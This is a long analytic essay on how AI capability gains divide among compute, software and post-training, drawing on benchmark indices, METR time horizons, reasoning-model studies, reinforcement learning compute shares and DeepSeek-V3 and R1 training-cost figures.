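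Combining many benchmarks reduces this problem, and the ECI now uses 41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. But the weight each benchmark gets is still somewhat arbitrary. The original version used each benchmark's average score instead of the results on individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would have doubled its influence.

Pass marks produce the most extreme shares. Suppose a regulator cares only about whether a model scores at least 50% on the hard benchmark. Neither compute nor algorithms are enough alone, so the Shapley rule gives each 50% of the credit, and leave-one-out gives each 100%. If the regulator lowers the pass mark to 10%, compute alone is enough and the algorithms add nothing, so their share is zero. The time horizon also has a pass mark, which is the success rate required of the agent. An improvement that mainly makes an agent more reliable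 on tasks it already completes most of the time would raise the length of task it completes 80% of the time more than the length it completes half the time.

### Tuning to tests, and easy tests as stand-ins for hard work

A company can raise a score by training on tasks that resemble the test. The post *How to game the METR plot* argues that this would be easy for the time horizon because only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the best models at the time, most of them cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning exercises. Solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen the horizon. Companies can buy or generate practice tasks of these kinds, and OpenAI has said that it targets such skills in its coding models. The post doesn't accuse companies of aiming at METR's graph, but warns that the graph measures the skills on which they already spend the most. METR (2026) has since enlarged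 its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, so each task affects the result less.

Tuning a model on practice tasks for a benchmark inflates estimates of software progress. The practice tasks add little to training compute, so an analyst who subtracts compute's contribution from the total will count the whole gain as software, even if the model has improved only on tasks that resemble the test.

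Benchmark tasks also tend to be easier than real work because they come with clear instructions and a checkable answer. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that at an 80% success rate, the task lengths inferred from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because they depend on converting one index to another and on companies' differing accounts of their own tasks. A constant 33-fold gap would not affect the shares on a logarithmic scale, since it would add the same amount at every date. But Naam also finds the gap widening. If ability at real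 work grows more slowly than benchmark scores, there is less progress to divide up, and known growth in compute explains a larger share of it.

### Three measures that sped up and one that did not

Different measures can also disagree about whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures and checked how well each curve predicted later models. Three showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. One straight line for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models fitted each of them best. The fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

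Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 may be an exception because it gives models unusually few resources. A model gets five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on working under those conditions. There is also only about a year of WeirdML V2 data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The agreement among the other three measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

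The first three measures show a sudden gain, and post-training and inference compute are the obvious candidates to explain it. Steady growth in compute and software would be enough to explain the WeirdML V2 results, which show no sudden gain.

### Models that outgrow the tests

The newest models are the hardest to place on any of these scales. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks, and researchers had often estimated how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it.

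An interval that wide makes attribution almost meaningless. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier, had a horizon of about five hours. Suppose we knew that extra compute alone would have doubled it to ten. If the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, compute explains 79% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If it is 66 hours, compute explains 27%. If it is 5.3 hours, software changes must have shortened the horizon. This calculation ignores the uncertainty about Opus 4.5, which would widen the range.

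By June, METR (2026) had run Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities, though the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend improvement. In September, METR (2026) concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, based mainly on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. That conclusion may well be right, but an analyst cannot turn "a substantial step" into a number of points or hours and then divide it among compute, data and algorithms.

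In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that models are quickly improving at skills relevant to AI research and becoming harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information and gives a time horizon of about one working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling time of 3.6 months.

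The results on judgment were much weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks matter because choosing what to work on is a large part of research, but nobody has a long enough series of past scores on them to compare with the growth of compute. The published shares therefore describe the work that is easiest to check, and reinforcement learning has probably contributed more to that work than to judgment.

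The usual method credits software with whatever gain compute does not explain, so errors in measuring capability also end up in software's share. The method underestimates that share when a new model hits the ceiling of the tests, and overestimates it when METR's estimates of how long people need for week-long tasks are too high. If the time horizon quadruples for each order of magnitude, overestimating those times by a factor of 2.3 would add about 0.6 orders of magnitude to software, nearly as much as a year's growth in frontier training compute.

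## Post-training and reasoning models since 2024

Before 2024, most evidence on post-training concerned individual techniques. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most single enhancements improved performance as much as using 5 to 30 times more training compute would. A yearly rate of progress would also depend on how many techniques developers adopt each year and how much their gains overlap. The main published estimate of that rate was 3× a year, from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic called this estimate informal and gave no reasoning for it.

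The two figures are hard to reconcile, because at 3× a year a single 5× enhancement would be worth about a year and a half of progress, and a 30× enhancement about three years. The 3× could be right if most of the gains overlapped or appeared on only a few tasks, as InstructGPT's did. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, whose gains were too large for a rough allowance like this to cover.

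### Converting the first reasoning models into compute

*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates the size of the improvement in terms of pretraining compute. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve relating the GPQA Diamond scores of OpenAI's ordinary GPT models to their pretraining compute. They then paired a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match o1's score, and divided this by GPT-4o's actual pretraining compute to get a compute-equivalent gain of about 9×.

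Ho and Berg repeated the calculation on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition. They also applied it to Anthropic's models by assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The gains ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. At Anthropic's 3× a year, a 10× gain would be about two years of post-training progress. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute.

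Much of the extra compute was used at inference, which the 10× figure leaves out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking turned off, and turning it on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20. Comparing the two settings, Ho and Berg credited about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer reasoning. Splitting the 10× evenly on a logarithmic scale gives a little over 3× for each.

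Like the gpt-oss-20b comparison, the estimate counts some of the gains from better software as gains from compute, so it understates the gain from reasoning. The model pairs are also guesses, since OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. The largest gains correspond to pretraining runs that nobody could carry out, because there is not enough text to train on.

The 10× figure applies mainly to questions with checkable answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its largest thinking budget, gained four times as much on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, and an improvement of more than five percentage points on most of the others. Reasoning models gained little on creative writing or on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that such tasks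 are harder to check and so harder to train on, but they note exceptions, such as a test of open-ended answers on which reasoning models beat the larger GPT-4.5.

### The speed-up in 2024

AI capabilities also began improving faster overall around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best ECI score rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizon beginning in October 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* compared METR's newer estimates with its original seven-month doubling time and found that growth had risen from about 3× a year to about 10×, which halved the doubling time.

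The fitted break in the ECI trend comes five months before the first reasoning model, so either the break's date is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress. The slower trend before the break is also uncertain, because it depends partly on scores from before 2023 that Epoch AI considers unreliable.

Epoch AI found that since September 2024 the ECI frontier has advanced 14 points a year, while ordinary models have advanced only 6. Ordinary models did not speed up, which supports the idea that reasoning models caused the acceleration. But ordinary models are a poor control group, because they might have improved faster if companies had not moved their best researchers and much of their compute to reasoning models.

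Epoch AI's comparison of fitted curves suggests that reasoning models brought both a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep. But within the same few months, developers used much more reinforcement learning, trained models to write out reasoning tokens, and used more inference compute on each answer. The break in the trend therefore can't show how much each change contributed. WeirdML V2, the only measure without a break, gives at most a hint about their separate effects.

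### Training compute moves to reinforcement learning

Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI illustrates this with rough costs for GPT-4.5 of $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. It estimates that, with the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could have brought a model with $20 million of pretraining to the same performance. This example restates the 10× gain in dollars and is not a second measurement of it.

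OpenAI used that saving to build GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks the company could not have applied the new methods to a model of GPT-4.5's size in time, because every experiment on a larger model costs more and good training tasks take time to collect. Earlier generations of GPT had each used about 100 times as much compute as the last. By that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

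Pretraining still improved models, but developers turned to reinforcement learning because its gains took much less compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight Llama 3 models, released within eight months of each other, to estimate how scores rise with pretraining compute. GPT-4.5, which used ten times GPT-4's compute, scored on or slightly above that trend. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because nearly two years of software improvements should have put GPT-4.5 well above a trend based on compute alone.

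Because of this change, the best models were no longer reliably the ones trained with the most compute. Epoch AI estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs were growing 5× a year, which would come to more than 50× over the same period. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than smaller rivals.

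Companies rarely disclose how they divide training compute between the stages. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) gives an illustration in which reinforcement learning added 1% to o1's pretraining compute and 10% to o3's. Redwood Research guessed that o3's reinforcement learning took as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining, which is roughly ten times Ord's figure for o3, and no public evidence settles which is closer. xAI showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

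The clearest statements about post-training's share of compute come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. It trained Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model as Composer 1, with 20 times as much reinforcement learning. Digital Applied (2026) quotes the company as saying that this post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Noqta (2026) reports that, according to Cursor, post-training used 85% of the training compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026.

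| Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | Total relative to pretraining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical model before September 2024 | 1% | 1.01× | Epoch AI |
| o3 | 10% | 1.1× | Ord's illustration |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | about 2× | xAI's chart, read by Ord |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | over 2× | Cursor, quoted by Digital Applied |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | about 6.7× | Noqta, citing Cursor |

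The 6ND rule, which estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, is off by 1% for the typical early model but underestimates Composer 2.5's compute by a factor of 6.7. An analyst using it would count the missing compute as software progress. The gap is 0.8 orders of magnitude, more than a year's growth in frontier training compute.

Cursor's ratios probably overstate the shift at companies that pretrain their own models. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model started from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot had already pretrained and released. Cursor paid nothing for that pretraining, so it had good reason to spend its budget elsewhere.

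Outside compute estimates for the newest frontier models are mostly guesses about pretraining. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI* reaches such a figure by assuming a cluster of about 200,000 H100 chips, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips, running at 40% utilization for three months. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes 8-bit calculations, and the total would halve if Anthropic had used 16-bit ones.

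Anthropic's chief science officer has said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). That can be consistent with the estimate for Mythos 5 if Mythos is an exception. It also means that a company's largest training run is a poor guide to how much compute its typical model used.

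Pretraining has also kept improving. In November 2026 OpenAI released measurements of how well its base models, before post-training, predict held-out code. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these measurements, which cover GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, as evidence that pretraining gains have continued. The measurements don't show whether compute, data or architecture produced the gains, and a training mix with more code would improve results on this test.

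### Ord's case for longer reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord thinks that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came from letting them write more. He reanalyzed the two Claude models that Ho and Berg studied. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different output lengths, then measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell below the line at its own, much shorter length. That gap is the gain from reinforcement learning with the number of tokens held fixed. The rest of the improvement came from using up to 30 times as many tokens.

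Ord's analysis corrects a problem in Ho and Berg's even split. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote extra tokens even with extended thinking off, and Ho and Berg counted the benefit of those tokens as a gain from training. Ord also divides up percentage points, whereas Ho and Berg divided up compute-equivalent gains.

Ord's calculation adds reinforcement learning first and longer reasoning second. But as Ord acknowledges, longer reasoning was useful largely because reinforcement learning had taught the model to use it. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have gained nothing from writing more, longer reasoning would get no credit when added first, and its Shapley value, the average over both orders, would be half of Ord's figure.

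| Test | Points from reinforcement learning at fixed length | Points from longer reasoning | Longer reasoning's share, Ord | Longer reasoning's share, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% | 41% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% | 31% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% | 46% |

The assumption is extreme because an ordinary model can gain something from extra tokens, for example by producing many answers and choosing one. The true Shapley share is therefore probably higher than the one in the last column. Still, the table shows that Ord's 82% is a sound estimate of the share of the improvement that users have to pay for each time, but a poor guide to reinforcement learning's contribution.

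Ord is more concerned about the cost of inference. A company pays for training once and can spread the expense over all its users, but it pays for inference with every answer. If progress depends on ever longer reasoning, new capabilities will arrive before anyone can afford to use them widely. Consistent with this view, Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the progress on GPQA Diamond disappears when running cost is held constant.

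Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) looked for the same pattern in METR's time horizons. Using a METR chart of time horizon against spending, Ord divided the cost of a task by the hours it would take a person. At its cheapest, o3 cost about $40 per hour of human work, and Grok 4 about $0.40. At its full time horizon of 1.5 hours, o3 cost about $350 per hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called the evidence moderate, because the chart covered few models and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's reasoning models from o1's prices.

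### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt responds in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) that inference spending should be compared with the cost of a person doing the same task, since longer tasks take people more work too. If a person charges $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $5, the model costs 5% of the human price. If the next model completes a four-hour task for $20, the cost has quadrupled but is still 5% of the human price. Greenblatt would count that as a more capable model doing a bigger job. Only gains that raise the percentage, such as completing the four-hour task for $80, depend on inference scaling in the sense that worries Ord, because they cannot continue once the model costs as much as a person.

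Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with some exceptions, such as the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post uses invented data to illustrate the argument, so it does more to clarify the question than to answer it. Ord's hourly cost already measures cost relative to human time, so he and Greenblatt largely agree on the test but disagree about the result.

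The evidence here favors Greenblatt. METR's chart shows how the time horizon changes with the budget allowed per task, and a model uses the whole budget mainly on tasks longer than its time horizon. Dividing the budget by the horizon therefore overstates the cost of a typical task, possibly by a lot. A rough calculation from METR's public token counts shows that the cost of successful runs did not trend upward relative to human cost as models improved. This calculation is also biased, because models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length.

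The high cost of a new capability also falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls very roughly 5–10× a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about 5× a year. Some of the fall in cost comes from distilling smaller models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than on real work.

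### Evidence that would separate the two

A direct test would train several copies of one base model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, then score each copy at several fixed output lengths. If more reinforcement learning raises scores at the same length, training is making the model better at each step. If it only extends the length up to which scores keep rising, the benefit depends on generating longer answers. Ord calls this the most important missing evidence, particularly for later generations of reasoning models.

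Comparisons of public models can't isolate the effect of post-training because too many other things change between models. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training and reinforcement learning alone drove 18 months of gains. If OpenAI did keep the same base, better pretraining can't explain the gains, but longer reasoning still could. Epoch AI has doubts about o3's base, so even ruling out pretraining is uncertain. DeepSeek's models don't allow a clean comparison either, because DeepSeek had partly distilled V3, the base for R1, from an earlier version of R1.

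Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 come closer to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning compute, since they share a base model. But Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks and used a new training method. When the model makes a local mistake, such as calling a tool that does not exist, the method inserts a hint at that point and trains the model to act as if it had seen the hint. Crediting the whole improvement to reinforcement learning compute would therefore include gains from better data and a better algorithm.

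How much post-training contributes may also depend on the base model. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning, so a developer with a weak base model would get less from the same post-training. Most independent groups cannot afford to test this at frontier scale. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, compares the cost of complete post-training to that of pretraining at the start of 2023.

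### A one-time step or a lasting rate

Part of the gain from reinforcement learning came from scaling it up from a small share of training compute, which cannot be repeated. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute 10× every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining after eight months, roughly what happened between o1 and Grok 4. Until then, each increase adds relatively little to total training compute. Once the two are equal, another 10× for reinforcement learning raises the total 5.5×, and further 10× increases raise it nearly 10×. Cursor and SpaceXAI are already training a larger model from scratch with ten times the total compute.

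How much this slows progress depends on how much extra reinforcement learning improves models, and estimates of that conflict. Ord compared two panels of OpenAI's original o1 chart and found that scores rose half as fast with reinforcement learning compute as with inference compute. By that measure, matching the gain from 100 times the inference takes about 10,000 times the reinforcement learning. He combined this with estimates of how much inference it takes to match a given increase in pretraining, and concluded that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. Tripling reinforcement learning would then be equivalent to only about 1.4 times the pretraining. According to Epoch AI's account of GPT-5, however, tripling post-training was at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

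Ord's figure is based on very little data. OpenAI removed the numbers from the chart's compute axes, so he inferred the scale from the spacing. A curve from the launch of o3, covering four orders of magnitude, is consistent with his estimate, but both curves only cover one company's models on competition mathematics. Epoch AI noted in its reply to Ord that a newer method, Scaled RL, has more than twice the slope of an older one on comparable tests, though at much smaller scales. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was 1% of the budget. There is better evidence that early reinforcement learning was inefficient than that it must remain so.

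*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the faster pace would end in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning became a large part of compute spending. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven, they would end up about ten times as long as the old trend implied, or about two years ahead of it. A reader saw signs of a slowdown in the time horizon at an 80% success rate, which rose quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to its earlier slope. At the usual 50% success rate, the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was 3.6 months. This does not show that reinforcement learning alone can sustain the pace, because by then developers were also training on better base models.

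## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: what a training-cost figure shows

Most companies keep the compute behind their best models secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published chip-hours, token counts and designs when it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, in January 2025. Many commentators took V3's published cost of $5.6 million as evidence that compute matters much less than American companies had assumed.

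### The published figures

DeepSeek pretrained V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip time for each stage of training.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
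| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 hourly rate is an assumed rental price, so the total is not a record of what DeepSeek paid. At $4 an hour, the same run would cost $11.2 million. DeepSeek notes beside the table that the total covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes staff costs. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because of these omissions. That criticism seems fairer when aimed at the headlines than at DeepSeek, which had listed nearly the same omissions itself.

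DeepSeek published the cost of R1's additional training in September 2025, with the peer-reviewed version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a trial version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. Generating training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 per chip-hour.

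The $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3, the model R1 was built from, which was 19 times as much. It also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory trials on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, which ran on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Headlines such as CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* make it easy to mistake the figure for the cost of the whole model. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* separates R1's cost from V3's and notes that outside estimates for V3 run from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, far above DeepSeek's own figure.

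### From dollars to FLOP

As a check on the V3 figure, the 6ND rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, based on 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, DeepSeek staff Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) count 250 billion operations per token, for a total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* compares the lower compute total with the chip time. An H800 can perform about 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 2.66 million hours could have supplied more than four times the compute that V3 needed, which implies a utilization of about 23%. Epoch AI thinks the reported cost is, if anything, high for a model of this design, and finds no evidence that DeepSeek understated it. As Amodei notes, outsiders can confirm the model's size but not the number of training tokens, so that input remains unverified.

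The cost of R1's reinforcement learning is harder to convert into compute. In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's training took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. The estimate assumed about 65,000 sample answers for each training step, but DeepSeek later disclosed 512 answers a step for 10,400 steps. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI had inferred from a chart, the training took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundredth of the estimate. The chip time cost about $200,000, a fifth of the estimate.

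The two corrections are consistent only if the chips ran at roughly 1% of their peak speed. The chips probably lost some time waiting for the longest answers, which could reach 65,536 tokens. As a result, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning added about 0.2% to V3's pretraining measured in FLOP, but almost 4% measured in chip-hours. These figures differ by a factor of about 20, so a comparison of post-training with pretraining needs to state its unit.

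### What similar models needed

DeepSeek tested V3, before post-training, against two dense models. One test was text prediction on the Pile, scored in bits per byte, a measure of loss that can be compared between models with different tokenizers. Lower scores are better.

| Base model | Operations per token | Training compute | Pile, bits per byte | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 250 billion | 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.548 | 64.4% |
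| Qwen2.5 72B | 394 billion | 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 0.638 | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2,448 billion | about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 0.542 | 52.8% |

The compute figure for Qwen2.5 is based on the 18 trillion training tokens that DeepSeek reports for it. The figure for Llama 3.1 is based on the assumption that Meta trained on as many tokens as DeepSeek did.

V3 predicts text about as well as Llama 3.1 405B and used about a tenth of the compute. The saving would look larger on MMLU-Pro, where V3 scored nearly 12 points higher. Part of that lead probably comes from DeepSeek's decision to raise the share of mathematics and code in its corpus. Qwen2.5 also beat Llama 3.1 on MMLU-Pro, with a fifth of the compute, although it was much worse at predicting the Pile. DeepSeek ran all of these tests itself, but with the same settings for every model. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with Llama 3 70B, which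 used about twice V3's compute and does significantly worse on benchmarks.

The tenfold saving in operations accounts for nearly all of the saving in chip time. V3 needed 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, so each H800 performed about 3.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second. An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak, roughly the utilization published for Llama 3.1, performs about 4 × 10^14. DeepSeek's engineers had to work hard to reach this ordinary speed because mixture-of-experts models are difficult to train on chips with slow connections.

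### Where the saving came from

DeepSeek published tests of several components, but most of them measure something other than training compute.

| Component | What DeepSeek measured | Effect on training cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B | Large, but no dense version of V3 exists for comparison |
| Multi-head latent attention | 70 KB of stored data per token, against 327 KB for Qwen2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B | Mostly saves memory when the model runs |
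| 8-bit arithmetic | Loss within 0.25% of 16-bit training | At most 2× in chip time |
| Overlapping communication with computation | The two would otherwise take about equal time | At most about 2× in chip time |
| Predicting two tokens at once | HumanEval up from 44.5% to 53.7%, MMLU down from 67.5% to 66.6% | Not converted into compute |
| New way of balancing work among experts | HumanEval up from 40.2% to 46.3%, MMLU down from 68.3% to 67.2% | Not converted into compute |
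| Better corpus | Nothing | Unknown |

Mixture of experts is almost certainly the largest source of savings. V3 sends each token to 8 of 256 specialized experts, plus one that every token uses. A commenter quoted earlier estimated that this one-in-32 ratio saves about 6×, given enough training tokens. V3 had plenty, about 400 per active parameter. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes credits the technique with only 2–3×, after a commenter pointed to refinements in V3's version. Under either estimate, other causes, including the data, account for part of the tenfold gap with Llama 3.1 405B.

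The technique also creates a communication problem. The experts are on different chips, so the cluster has to move data between chips for nearly every token in nearly every layer. Epoch AI calculated that delivering tokens to their experts over the cluster's network would have taken 11 days, and that the remaining transfers could have brought the total above the run's 55 days. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines, reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for moving data, and scheduled the transfers to happen during computation. These measures reduced the run's dollar cost but not its FLOP count.

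Latent attention is the component most likely to mislead someone adding up training savings, because its main benefit is making V3 cheaper to run on long texts. When a model generates text, it stores data about every earlier token in a key-value cache, and reading this cache often limits its speed. DeepSeek's method stores a compressed version and expands it when needed, which requires more arithmetic. The method may also have improved quality. DeepSeek's tests on the previous model, V2, showed gains over other ways of shrinking the cache, but Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust those tests.

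DeepSeek tested multi-token prediction and the balancing method on models of about V2's size. Each reduced loss by less than 1% but raised scores on HumanEval, a coding test, by far more. An analyst would therefore give these changes almost no credit based on loss but a lot based on coding scores.

Nobody has measured how much the data contributed. DeepSeek attributes V3's improvement over V2 to architecture, a larger model trained on more tokens, and better data, but does not separate their effects.

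Much of V3's design was also old by December 2024. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture-of-experts language models back to Google's GShard in 2020 and notes that DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. Latent attention came with V2 later that year. Part of V3's lead over Llama 3 therefore reflects what developers had learned in the meantime, and the passage of time should not be counted as a separate cause.

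### Distillation, admitted and alleged

DeepSeek openly used one form of distillation when it post-trained V3 on examples written by an internal version of R1. To measure the effect, it trained the older V2.5 with and without such examples. They raised scores from 31.1% to 37.4% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, and from 74.6% to 83.2% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, where the answers also became twice as long. V3's budget lists only 5,000 chip-hours for post-training, far too few to include training a teacher like R1-Zero, which took about 100,000. The $5.6 million figure therefore omits some of the compute behind V3's scores, as DistilBERT's figure did.

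The more contentious question is whether DeepSeek trained on the outputs of American models. DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data from OpenAI. It concedes that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek said R1's success did not depend on training on rivals' outputs. Amodei took no position on the allegations and took DeepSeek at its word.

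R1-Zero supports part of the denial. It started from V3's pretrained version and received rewards for correct answers, without first imitating worked examples from people or other models. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, so a gain of that size evidently didn't require copying a rival's reasoning. The experiment doesn't measure how much the base model had already learned from the web, and DeepSeek notes that the pretraining corpus contained a lot of mathematical reasoning, which made the reinforcement learning easier. Pretraining a second copy of V3 without the suspect pages would answer this and cost about $5 million. If V3 did learn a lot from American models' answers, part of its tenfold saving should be credited to the compute that trained those models.

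### Did V3 show that compute matters less?

*DeepSeek made it even harder for US AI companies* describes how Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025, as investors reacted to a story that a small Chinese company had matched billion-dollar models for millions. R1's price made the story more believable, since R1 cost about 27 times less to use than OpenAI's o1. But Epoch AI attributes that gap mostly to OpenAI's large profit margin, which is unrelated to training. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared R1's $294,000 with Amodei's projection that a new model could one day cost $100 billion to build. The first figure is the cost of teaching an existing model to reason, while the second is a forecast for the most expensive future run.

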